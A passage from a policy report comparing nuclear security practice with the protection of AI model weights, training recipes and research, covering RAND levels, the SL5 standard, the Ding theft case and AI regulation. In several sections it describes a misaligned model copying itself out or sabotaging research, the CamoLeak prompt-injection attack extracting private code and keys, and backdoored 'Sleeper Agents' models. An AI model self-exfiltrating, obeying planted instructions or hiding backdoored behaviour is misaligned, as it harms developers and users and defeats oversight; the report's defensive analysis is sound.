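RAND then describes five security levels, each meant to stop attackers of the matching capacity. Every level includes the measures below it:

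- **Level 1** relies on ordinary commercial security, such as a second proof of identity at login.
- **Level 2** keeps the weights on servers and off employees' own devices, and tracks every copy.
- **Level 3** moves the weights to a few dedicated machines. Authorised staff work with them only through software that makes copying hard.
- **Level 4** isolates the storage and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave it.
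- **Level 5** puts the weights on a completely separate network, except when the model is serving customers, and supervises everyone who goes near them.

Levels 3, 4 and 5 also call for two, four and eight independent layers of defence, respectively. RAND defines levels 1 to 4 as protection that can "likely" stop the attackers each level is meant for. Its definition of level 5 is weaker, requiring only that someone could plausibly claim the protection stops such attackers. In 2024, RAND judged that level 5 was not yet possible and expected developers to need help from national security agencies to reach it.

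The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought level 3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some also wanted to cut access to the weights to at most a few dozen people, which others thought unnecessary or unworkable. The upper levels are therefore informed judgements, and RAND presents them as a starting point rather than a mandatory standard.

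### Grading by attacker or by consequence

The IAEA sets a computer's security level by the harm that would result if someone compromised its function, while RAND sets it by the attacker the system can withstand. A nuclear operator also needs to know which attackers it faces, but the state describes them in the design basis threat.

Under RAND's levels, each developer decides for itself which attackers to prepare for. A company can therefore build level 3 protection without assessing whether its model is dangerous enough to need level 4.

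METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of 12 companies' policies by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists capability thresholds among the features they share. These are points at which a model's abilities would pose a severe risk and require new protection. A developer that ties a RAND security level to each threshold is using something close to the IAEA's method, because the possible harm determines how strict the security must be.

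The main difference is that the state describes the attackers and sets the scale for rating harm in the nuclear case, while an AI developer writing its own policy does both itself. Two companies with equally dangerous models could therefore prepare for very different attackers, and a thief would target the less protected company.

Grading security levels by the attacker they should stop makes the lower levels easier to test. A developer could hire ten experienced professionals for several months and see whether they reach the weights. RAND recommends elite outside testers from level 3 upwards. No company can hire 1,000 people with secret state knowledge, so a claim to have reached level 5 would depend much more on analysing the design.

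### A draft standard for the top level

In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, published the first detailed attempt to specify level 5. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, set out 43 controls in ten families, from access control to supply chains. The standard is at version 0.1, and they expect to change it substantially.

The standard is an "overlay" on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls. The catalogue often leaves blanks for each organisation to fill in, and the overlay fills some of them for AI. For example, under one control, only suitably cleared people may enter a facility unescorted. Thiergart and colleagues specify the highest of five staff sensitivity tiers and require two such people to be present at all times. They leave most ordinary controls to existing government standards.

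The group aims for leading developers to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. The date is based on the group's main scenario, a company close to automating its own AI research. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028.

Version 0.1 concentrates on what developers must start years ahead:

- **Buildings.** Secure areas need radio shielding, continuous walls without windows, and double-door entrances that admit one person at a time. These are hard to add to a finished data centre.
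- **Chips.** AI chips need to store their own secret keys, check the code they run and keep the host computer out of their memory. Manufacturers have to design this in before they finalise a chip, so developers must ask for it early.
- **People.** The developer needs a system for vetting and monitoring staff. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough against a hostile state without government help.

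The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* predicts that, on the present path, companies will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches level 5.

### Enclaves and zones

The design resembles a nuclear site's zones. A developer builds a network with no outside connections and, inside it, smaller "weight enclaves" for the machines that need direct access to the most dangerous models to train them, run them or study their inner workings. Staff and AI systems do the rest of their research on the wider network, where they can run new code in confined environments without a full human review.

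| | IAEA guidance for nuclear computers | SL5 standard for weights |
|---|---|---|
| What decides the level | Harm from a compromise | Capacity of the attacker |
| Strictest level | 1 | 5 |
| Grouping | Small zones of systems with the same level | Enclaves, each inside one facility |
| Data flow at the strictest level | One way, out of the reactor protection system | Both ways, with a limit on what leaves |
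| Software | Simple, with unused features removed | Only code that staff have tested, approved and signed |
| Avoiding a shared flaw | Different devices at successive boundaries | Two encryption devices from different suppliers on links between sites |
| Staff | Two people present | Two people present |

Both methods put valuable systems in a few places with small, well-guarded boundaries. This matters for weights because a thief who takes one forgotten copy bypasses the protections on all the others. RAND lists theft of less secure copies as a separate attack route. South Korean reactor documents leaked in much the same way in 2014, from email accounts outside the company's network.

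The SL5 standard is stricter than nuclear practice in one respect. Enclaves may not connect directly to each other, and any transfer above the outgoing limit must be carried on encrypted drives. Developers that train one model across several data centres need to exchange huge amounts of data, and Thiergart and colleagues accept that their rule may make this infeasible. They ask for evidence on whether encrypted long-distance links could be safe enough instead.

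Keeping software simple may be harder still. According to IFP, an American think tank, codebases at leading AI companies can run to billions of lines. No one could check all of that by hand, so the enclave's security depends on the developer letting in as little of it as possible.

### Limiting what leaves

A one-way link is enough for a reactor protection system, which only sends out readings. A model in use has to accept questions and send back answers, so a single one-way link cannot protect it.

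Thiergart and colleagues instead use hardware to cap how much data can leave an enclave. The weights are far larger than the text a model writes, so a low cap can let answers through while making the theft of the whole file very slow:

time to copy the weights = size of the file ÷ rate at which data can leave

Suppose the file is 2 terabytes and each active user receives 100 bytes a second, or about 17 words of text. The developer sets the cap just high enough to serve everyone. These figures are invented, but they show how quickly the protection weakens as a service grows:

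| Active users at one site | Cap | Time to copy the file using the whole cap | Time using 1% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 megabytes a second | 231 days | 63 years |
| 1 million | 100 megabytes a second | 5.6 hours | 23 days |

A thief who used the whole connection would cut off every customer and soon be noticed. A thief who used 1% of it might escape attention, so the second column of times matters more. The cap is an excellent defence for a research team of 1,000, even if nobody detects the theft, but for a popular chatbot it only gives the security team a few weeks to detect it.

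Some of RAND's experts called such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. Both groups could be right about different services. A developer could keep each cap low by dividing a million users among 1,000 enclaves, but would then have to guard 1,000 copies of the weights. The limits also protect smaller models less, because their weights are closer in size to their output.

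### Protecting weights from tampering

Nuclear operators worry most about someone secretly altering a system, but RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights deals only with theft, not integrity or availability. A developer that followed it alone would have no specific plan for someone inserting a hidden behaviour into a model.

The SL5 standard covers all three properties. Chips inside an enclave must reject any code or firmware that lacks a valid cryptographic signature, even if an attacker controls the host computer. Every approved action must also be safe in combination with the others, because an attacker might chain several harmless operations to get data out. Thiergart and colleagues say current chips do not prevent this, but describe two promising methods.

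These checks protect the finished file and the machines that run it. But a model's behaviour comes from its training data, much of which developers collect from public sources, so an attacker could corrupt the model without entering the building. Under the standard, developers therefore hold all outside data in a separate staging area until software has screened it, and people review what the software flags.

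Nobody knows how to do this screening reliably. A power station's filter can reject an implausible temperature because engineers know the normal range, but web pages and code written to mislead a model have no equivalent range. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available methods are inadequate against sophisticated attackers, and tell developers to use those methods while also funding research.

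They also count the AI model itself as a possible insider, since a misaligned model might sabotage research or try to copy itself to an outside system. The cap on outgoing data would hinder this copying as well as theft by people. Version 0.1 has no measures aimed specifically at misaligned models.

### Running a model for the public

The public cannot reach any part of the SL5 network. This design suits a company that uses its best model only for its own research, but a company that sells access to the same model has to keep working copies on machines connected, directly or indirectly, to the internet. The strictest protection then covers only some of the copies. RAND made a similar exception for production use in its level 5 and called for research into how to close the gap.

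Confidential computing offers partial protection by keeping data encrypted except inside a protected part of a processor. A company can then run a model for customers without letting the data centre's staff or an intruder on the host computer read the weights. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured confidential computing as a next step, although it was not ready for large-scale use in mid-2024. A white paper from Anthropic describes how to design such a service to protect the weights, the users' data or both.

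The hardware still has limits. Thiergart and colleagues note that memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips relies on the host's main processor, and that commercial suppliers do not promise protection against physical attacks on the chip. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, proposes stronger protection built into dedicated hardware and suggests that this could make AI usable in sensitive national security settings where today's protected processors are inadequate.

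RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) is more optimistic than its report of two years earlier. It concludes that governments and companies could now use proven technology to build level 5 centres for running finished models. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts, joins them with one-way links and uses mathematical proof to check the most important components.

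The new centres do a much narrower job, so this conflicts with the earlier verdict less than it seems to. They run fixed software, have few connections and admit hardly anyone. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency services and pilot projects. It also advises starting on detailed design and prototypes, so there is no working example yet to support the claim that they can be built.

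A centre like this resembles a reactor protection system in that it does one task, changes rarely and has few people near it. The developer of a consumer chatbot, by contrast, updates it often, adds tools that connect it to other services and needs it to be available to anyone at any hour. Nuclear methods can protect weights well if the developer gives up much of that flexibility. That is a reasonable requirement for a model that could help someone kill many people, but a hard one to justify for an ordinary writing assistant.

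### Copying a model through its answers

Even perfect protection of the weights file does not prevent imitation, because people can use a model's responses without breaking into the developer's network. In **distillation**, someone trains another model on those responses. In **extraction**, someone uses them to work out parts of the original model.

RAND includes both among its routes for theft, and its experts agreed they were very unsure how well such methods work. From level 3 up, RAND calls for developers to limit how often one account can query the model and to watch for suspicious patterns. For the same reason, Thiergart and colleagues list a model's outputs among the assets that need protection.

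A nuclear operator can refuse harmless-looking requests if it suspects someone is combining the answers to work out something sensitive. Refusing doesn't interfere with its business of selling electricity, from which customers learn nothing about how to attack the plant. An AI company sells the answers themselves, and questions from someone trying to copy the model may look just like a customer's. Limits on each account also do little against someone who opens many accounts.

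Imitating a model gives a rival less than stealing its weights. The rival still has to train its own model, and ends up with similar abilities rather than the original model. A developer can also withhold some of the most important information. If a model reliably refuses to explain how to carry out an attack, an imitator has fewer examples of such explanations to learn from, though general skill at programming or chemistry may still carry over.

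### Weights that nobody can recall

Some developers publish their weights. The NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, gives the example of Mistral AI, a French company that released its Mixtral 8x7B model over a decentralized file-sharing network. Anyone with suitable hardware can run such a model privately. This helps hospitals and banks, which may not want to send their data to an AI company, but it also makes misuse harder to notice.

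RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model once it is public. Developers therefore have to test for dangerous capabilities first and publish last. The IAEA's advice to be cautious before the first release applies more strongly to model weights, because a nuclear site can change its locks and guard shifts after a leak. The developer of a published model can release a safer version, but cannot make anyone switch to it.

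Weights have also leaked by accident. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. Its examples are a Meta model that appeared online in 2023 and a Mistral model whose leak the company's chief executive confirmed in January 2024.

### What the companies promise

Anthropic has published the most detailed history of its commitments. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was a public promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safety and security measures that kept the risk acceptable. The measures were graded into AI Safety Levels, and the third, ASL-3, included a security standard.

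Anthropic's ASL-3 and RAND's level 3 cover different attackers, despite their similar names. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers covered by the ASL-3 security standard, according to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026). It had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's influence. RAND's level 3 covers insiders by definition, including senior researchers. A company could therefore meet ASL-3 without being prepared for an insider like A. Q. Khan.

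In October 2024 Anthropic gave a non-binding description of the controls it planned for ASL-3, many of which it said were already in place. Several resemble controls used at nuclear sites. Employees would need a stated reason and a colleague's approval to access the weights, and their access would be temporary, with the fewest possible permissions. Researchers would get tools that did not access the weights directly. The company also planned to plant fake weights files to detect intruders who opened them.

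Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this the policy's most significant update so far. The company now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the industry. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a paraphrase of the announcement, one reason was that a company might be unable to meet the higher security requirements alone, and Anthropic cited RAND's finding that protection against leading states was not yet possible.

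The new policy is more realistic, but its commitment is weaker. Under the old wording, a company that could not secure a dangerous model was not supposed to train or deploy it. Anthropic now publishes safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models, and says it remains free to pause development even when the policy does not require it. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from 8 July, keeps the goals and reports and provides for outside review. Since April, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, has had the power to request these reviews and has had to approve the reviewers.

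OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are also among the 12 policies that METR compared. The policies' shared features include the capability thresholds described above and measures to keep unauthorised people from the weights. Such written commitments are comparable to the security plan that a nuclear operator submits to its regulator. Operators do not always follow these plans, and Sellafield was convicted for failing to follow its approved one.

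There is little outside evidence of what developers have achieved. The Institute for Security and Technology states that best practice at leading companies does not reach level 5. The Task Force has an interest in drawing attention to the gap, but it also consulted senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. In the talk *Security*, the Task Force's leader said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own laptops, but expected this to become rarer. A company that did this would fall short of RAND's level 2 on that point.

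Assessors also lack an agreed standard. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that existing standards do not define weights or training runs as critical data, and that the industry has no common terms for incidents such as the theft of a model. Developers either treat their sites as ordinary data centres or invent their own controls. NIST, the US standards agency, is working on both problems. Its draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (July 2026) examines the threats to AI data centres and the gaps in their security. In 2025, NIST also began work on AI overlays to the catalogue that the SL5 Task Force used.

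Counting known thefts would not show how well model weights are protected. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top state attacks they knew of had never become public.

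## Can need to know work for training recipes and unpublished AI research?

A developer can keep a weights file on a few guarded machines, but the people building the next model must know much of its training recipe. To protect such knowledge, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely mainly on compartmentalisation, dividing information among separate groups so that few people or systems hold all of it. They describe five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, each meant to stop one of RAND's five classes of attacker.

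These levels supplement the protection of weights, and a company can choose different levels for its weights and its research. It might protect its weights at level 4 and its research at level 2 if it thinks thieves are more likely to target the weights.

### One question at five levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with an invented researcher, Dr Chen, whose team decides which training data to collect. Another team has a recipe that trains models with much less computing power than competitors need, and Chen wants to know how that reduction depends on the data.

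In a company with no restrictions, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read, and Chen downloads it to a laptop. An attacker who breaks into any of those accounts gets the recipe. At ISL1 the company encrypts and logs its messages, but anyone who can log in can still open the recipe.

**ISL2** introduces an informal need to know. The recipe team shares its files only with its own members and people who have an explicit need. Chen's manager asks the head of that team, who provides a summary of how the savings vary with the data. The restriction depends on managers' judgement, and little software enforces it.

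**ISL3** adds formal labels and compartments with meaningless codewords. The recipe belongs to ALPINE and Chen works in SUMMIT. Someone cleared for ALPINE writes the summary and sends it through a logged channel. Nobody has sent anything from ALPINE to SUMMIT before, so the monitoring software raises an alert.

**ISL4** gives each compartment its own encryption keys, so an intruder who controls every SUMMIT server learns nothing about ALPINE. Two people must approve Chen's request. The summary carries a hidden mark that identifies Chen's copy, and the operating system tracks any document Chen makes from it.

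**ISL5** puts the teams in separate, isolated buildings. Chen does not know who works on the recipe and sends the question through administrators who are not allowed to see technical content. Two researchers prepare the summary, a security officer reviews it, and two people carry it across on removable media.

Chen gets much the same summary at every level from ISL2 upwards. The stricter levels make it harder for a spy to get anything more and easier to trace a leak, but every question takes longer to answer. The example suits compartmentalisation because Chen knows exactly what to ask. If the recipe contained a surprising detail that suggested a better way to choose data, the people who wrote it might leave it out because they didn't realise it mattered to Chen's team.

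Each level keeps the measures of the levels below it and adds more:

| Level | Examples of added measures | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| ISL2 | Access according to job, security training, formal exit procedures | Small |
| ISL3 | Sensitivity labels, no personal devices, limits on copying text and capturing screens, software that flags unusual behaviour | Noticeable, but similar to what security-conscious defence contractors already accept |
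| ISL4 | Two people needed to open the most sensitive files, false details planted to trace leaks, travel limits, review of publications | Likely to change how the whole organisation works |
| ISL5 | Shielded buildings, government-style vetting, no remote work, possibly housing on site | Years of preparation, and perhaps government help |

ISL5's rules on staff would be especially hard for an AI company. Only people cleared by a single country could see the most sensitive insights, which would exclude foreign researchers. Nobody could work in two of the top compartments at once, although Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. They do not estimate how much research a company would lose.

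### Where the levels come from

Ten of the study's 20 experts attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten took part separately. The researchers also held 45-minute interviews with eight experts, and identified 44 ways to steal an insight, in nine categories that range from running unauthorised code to bribery and attacks on suppliers.

Thirty-eight of the 44 came from RAND's earlier study of model weights. The six new ones are:

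- training data poisoned so that a model later leaks secrets
- what former employees know
- seemingly innocent questions that draw out information
- watching or listening from outside a building
- recording devices hidden inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder

Most of these would be useless for stealing weights, but one picture of a whiteboard may be enough to steal an idea.

The experts gave yes-or-no answers on whether each class of attacker could use each method and whether defences would help. The researchers combined the answers, converted them to a five-point scale and looked for levels where the defences seemed too weak or too strict. A high score therefore means that most of the experts thought an attack was feasible, not that such attacks happen often.

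The experts worried most about people, especially employees who give something away in a casual conversation or a conference talk. They thought that even the weakest attackers could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also cite a 2016 experiment at 46 companies, in which testers tried to obtain sensitive information just by looking around and succeeded in 91% of attempts.

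The experts largely agreed on ISL1 and ISL2 but disagreed about two features of the higher levels. Some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most from intelligence considered them essential against hostile states. The experts also disagreed about measures that reduce productivity. Both sides generally accepted that strict security was expensive and necessary against the strongest attackers, but they disagreed about whether a particular company's secrets were worth the expense.

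Most of the experts were security specialists, so the study is much better evidence on how secrets leak than on how keeping them burdens researchers.

### What Google restricted and what it missed

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took confidential files about the chips and software the company uses to train its models. This is the best-documented theft from an AI developer, and it needed none of the methods that shielded rooms are meant to stop. The files were not training recipes or weights, but Google had restricted access to them in a similar way.

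The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) lists Google's precautions. Only employees whose duties related to the subject could open the files. Google logged file transfers, required two-factor authentication, and compared where an account logged in with where its owner had badged in. It also limited network access from certain countries, including China, and had staff sign confidentiality agreements.

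Between May 2022 and May 2023, Ding moved more than 1,000 files to a personal account. He copied their text into the notes application on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them, which helped him avoid immediate detection. During that time he was in contact with a Chinese start-up that had offered him a job as chief technology officer.

Google first noticed Ding uploading files in December 2023, while he was in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Google discovered the earlier uploads three weeks later, after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own company. It also found that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge on three days to make it look as if he was at his American office.

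The evidence had been in Google's logs for up to 19 months. ISL3 includes software that looks for unusual behaviour and controls on copying text into unapproved applications, and either might have exposed Ding sooner.

Google's version of need to know may also have been too loose, because a file can relate to someone's duties without being necessary for them. Ding wrote software for graphics processors, which Google buys from another company, but the stolen files included detailed designs of a different chip that Google develops itself. He may have needed some of that information, but a test based on what his tasks required would probably have reduced what he could steal.

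In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August the judge overturned the espionage convictions because there was too little evidence that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stand, though Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge describing the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". If that is right, Google's controls failed for a year to stop a thief who was not especially skilled.

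On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*), almost three years after Google discovered the theft.

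### When an engineer joins a competitor

Elon Musk's company xAI sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025. It alleged that Li had admitted stealing trade secrets about its chatbot, Grok, to take to OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*. In its complaint, xAI said it had confidentiality agreements and software to detect copying, but that it found the relevant records only after Li had resigned.

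The following month xAI also sued OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that case in February 2026 but let xAI try again. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) quotes her finding that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI around the same time, but not to any misconduct by OpenAI itself.

In June Lin dismissed the case for good. According to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything confidential, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have revealed it. Her ruling covers OpenAI's conduct and does not settle the separate claims against Li.

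xAI also complained that OpenAI had asked Li about past projects. Lin called such questions a routine part of hiring and warned that xAI's argument could make employers liable whenever they asked about a candidate's earlier work. Her view is sensible, because engineers could hardly change jobs otherwise. But it means a developer can expect little help from the courts if a competitor benefits from what the developer's former staff remember.

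Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that employees who leave may not realise that some of what they know is secret. An exit interview can't make them forget a useful method, so need-to-know rules have to limit what employees learn while they still work for the company.

### An assistant that has read everything

An AI assistant that helps staff write code is most useful if it can search all of a company's code and documents. But if it can read files that the person using it can't, that person may get restricted information just by asking a question. This can happen without anyone intending it. For example, the assistant might complete a line of code with a method that another team was keeping confidential.

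Attackers can also exploit an assistant's broad access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe CamoLeak, a weakness that researchers demonstrated in GitHub Copilot Chat in 2025. An attacker could plant instructions that the assistant would follow, and so extract source code and access keys from other people's private projects.

At ISL2, a company reviews any use of sensitive research as training data and keeps the resulting model inside the same security boundary as the research. At ISL4, it bans coding assistants that send data to an outside supplier and removes as many of the services shared between its most sensitive compartments as possible. Those services would presumably include any assistant that the compartments share.

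If a company at ISL2 or ISL3 wants to keep a shared assistant, the simplest safeguard would be to limit it to files that the person asking is allowed to open. This follows the IAEA's principle of least privilege, which applies to machines as well as people.

But that safeguard works only for information the assistant looks up. If the company trained the assistant on everyone's code, one team's methods may be in its weights, and nobody can reliably keep the assistant from revealing those methods to some users but not others. The company would have to train a separate model for each compartment or leave its most sensitive work out of the training data.

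An assistant that runs experiments for several teams creates a further problem, because its notes and logs combine information from all of them. The company should protect those records at least as strictly as the most sensitive file the assistant has read. The IAEA gives similar advice on servers that hold large collections of documents.

### What secrecy could cost

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argues against developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) in secret. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Kokotajlo argues that if a company developed it secretly, only a few insiders could check the safety plan for flaws, without help from the much larger number of experts outside, and a small group would end up controlling an extremely powerful technology.

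Kokotajlo also signed the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), along with other current and former employees of leading AI companies. The letter said that the companies had a great deal of non-public information about their systems' abilities and the adequacy of their safeguards, but only weak obligations to share it with governments and none to share it with civil society.

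*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that a few leaders with exclusive access to advanced AI could use it to seize power. Strict compartments could make such a plan harder to detect, because most employees would see only their own part of the work.

Compartments could also obstruct a company's own safety staff. To find out why a model deceives its users, a researcher may need to compare its training data, its recipe and its test results. If the company kept these in separate top compartments, nobody could compare them, because the ISL5 rule bars anyone from working in two top compartments. The company could exempt a small safety team, but its members would then be the best targets for a spy.

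It is hard to say how much outsiders lose now. Shlegeris's guess of about 2.5 months' foresight suggests a modest loss, but Shlegeris expects the gap to widen if one company pulls ahead. That is close to the situation that worries Kokotajlo. The objection will therefore probably grow stronger as the secrets become more valuable.

### Sharing selectively and protecting people who warn

A developer can keep research secret from the public and still share information with trusted safety researchers, either under a confidentiality agreement or by answering their questions with a summary like the one Chen received. Evaluators with inside access can also check the developer's claims without publishing its methods. These arrangements partly answer Kokotajlo's objection because they bring in more expertise. They do less to limit concentrated power if the developer decides whom to trust, since it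 can leave out its harshest critics.

Protected whistleblowing lets employees report problems without the company's permission. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include it at ISL2, where staff should be able to report security concerns, including abuses by insiders, without fear of reprisal. The wording does not clearly cover someone who thinks a model is dangerous or that managers are hiding a bad test result.

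The signatories of the 2024 letter wanted an anonymous way to take such concerns to the company's board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also accepted that companies need to protect trade secrets. These aims are often compatible, because a report that a model failed a safety test rarely has to include the model's training recipe.

However, the stricter security levels make whistleblowing riskier. At ISL4, a company may monitor what its staff write, and may plant details that identify the source of a leak. These measures can expose an employee who warns a regulator as easily as one who sells secrets to a competitor. To protect whistleblowers, a company would have to keep its security team from monitoring the reporting channel. Preferably, someone outside the company would run the channel.

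Need to know also limits what employees can report. One person may see a worrying test result while another knows that managers have decided to release the model anyway, and neither has much to report alone. A reporting body that hears from both could connect the two facts, which is another reason to send reports to a single place.

### Guarding capability methods and publishing safety methods

A company could avoid many of these drawbacks if it could keep secret the research that makes models more capable and publish the research that makes them safer. Some work is easy to sort. A faster way to move data between chips mostly makes training cheaper, so a company can keep it secret with little harm to safety. A company should usually publish a finding that a common safeguard does not work, at least once other developers have had time to respond.

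RLHF, the method based on people's preferences, is much harder to categorize. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues credit it with improving both a model's usability and its alignment (here meaning how well the model does what people intend), so labeling it only a capability method or only a safety method would have been wrong.

Another of their examples is training a second model to judge a first model's answers. A developer can use the judge to pick out the best solutions to mathematical problems, which improves performance. A judge could also look for signs that a model is misbehaving, and much of the technique may be the same.

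Research on attacks poses a different problem, because publishing it can help both defenders and attackers. For "Sleeper Agents", Anthropic trained models to insert security flaws into code when the stated year was 2024 instead of 2023, and found that standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Other developers could learn from the paper that they could not rely on that training to clean up a tampered model, but potential attackers could also learn that their tampering might survive it.

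Dividing a single result is easier than sorting whole fields of research. A company can publish a finding and withhold the method, as with the hypothetical test result on a dangerous capability. It could then share the method with selected researchers so that they can repeat the experiment. Otherwise, outsiders have to take the company's word for the finding.

Need to know works poorly for simple ideas. Someone who understands the basic principle of RLHF can start trying to reproduce it, so the company has to either publish the idea or keep it secret. If the method would make every competitor's models safer without making them much more capable of harm, the company should probably publish it, even if it loses its lead. But the company is a poor judge of this, because it can protect its lead by calling any borderline result a capability method.

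## Who would decide which AI information is secret?

A nuclear operator classifies most of its own documents under rules that a state authority writes and enforces. In the IAEA's model, that authority defines which information is sensitive, regulates the organisations that hold it, requires them to report incidents and punishes breaches. Current AI laws partly cover regulation, reporting and punishment, but do very little to define which information is sensitive.

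Penalties need a basis in legislation. The IAEA advises states to penalise specific kinds of breach, for example with fines, criminal penalties or suspension of an operator's authorisation. The penalties should apply to anyone who discloses, stores, changes or falsifies sensitive information without permission. If several authorities share the work, the state should coordinate them so that each knows what it is accountable for.

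### What California requires

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025 (archived copy in AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Its main duties apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

These developers must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". But California sets no minimum level of protection, and the requirement does not cover training recipes or unpublished research.

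A developer can therefore comply with the law by choosing modest security and describing it accurately. It breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework or misleads the public about that framework. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company of this size. Sellafield was also convicted of failing to follow its own plan, but a regulator had first approved that plan as good enough.

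The rule on reporting incidents has a larger gap. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But the theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence agency stole the weights of a developer's best model, this law would not require the developer to report the theft unless someone was killed or injured as a result.

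SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. Only officials with a specific need to know may read the summaries, and the public cannot obtain them under the state's records law.

A developer also may not retaliate against employees who give the attorney general or a federal authority evidence of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees, such as an engineer who comes across a hidden test result, have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

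### Europe and Britain

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign it must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. They must also report any theft of weights as a serious incident, generally within five days of learning of it, whether or not anyone has been hurt. This is much closer to nuclear practice than California's rule. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

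Britain has no comparable law. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists statutory access to models, mandatory incident reporting and whistleblower protection among the gaps. The government's AI Security Institute tests leading models before companies deploy them, according to a minister's written answer (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). Without statutory access, the institute depends on the companies' cooperation.

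| Function | Civil nuclear sector, as the IAEA advises | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Define sensitive information | The state sets a scale of harm and classification levels | California and the EU single out weights, but neither sets levels of secrecy |
| Regulate its holders | The authority sets requirements and inspects | Developers largely choose their own security measures |
| Require incident reports | Mandatory, with a deadline | California requires a report of stolen weights only after death or injury; the EU code requires one for the theft itself |
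| Punish breaches | Fines, prosecution, loss of authorisation | Fines in California and the EU |

Criminal trade-secret law partly fills the last row, because prosecutors can charge a thief such as Linwei Ding, but it does not penalise a company that protected its secrets badly.

### Controls on exports

Governments have also tried to control the export of AI information. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the unpublished weights of certain models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In May 2025, just before most companies had to comply, the department announced that it was withdrawing the rule.

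An export rule limits who a company may send a file to, but it does little to prevent theft unless the government also makes secure storage a condition of the export licence.

The threshold of 10^26 operations, which California also uses, is easy to apply because developers know how much computing power they have used. But it is a poor guide to harm. As developers learn to do more with less computing power, a fixed threshold can miss later models that are as dangerous as the ones it was meant to catch. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

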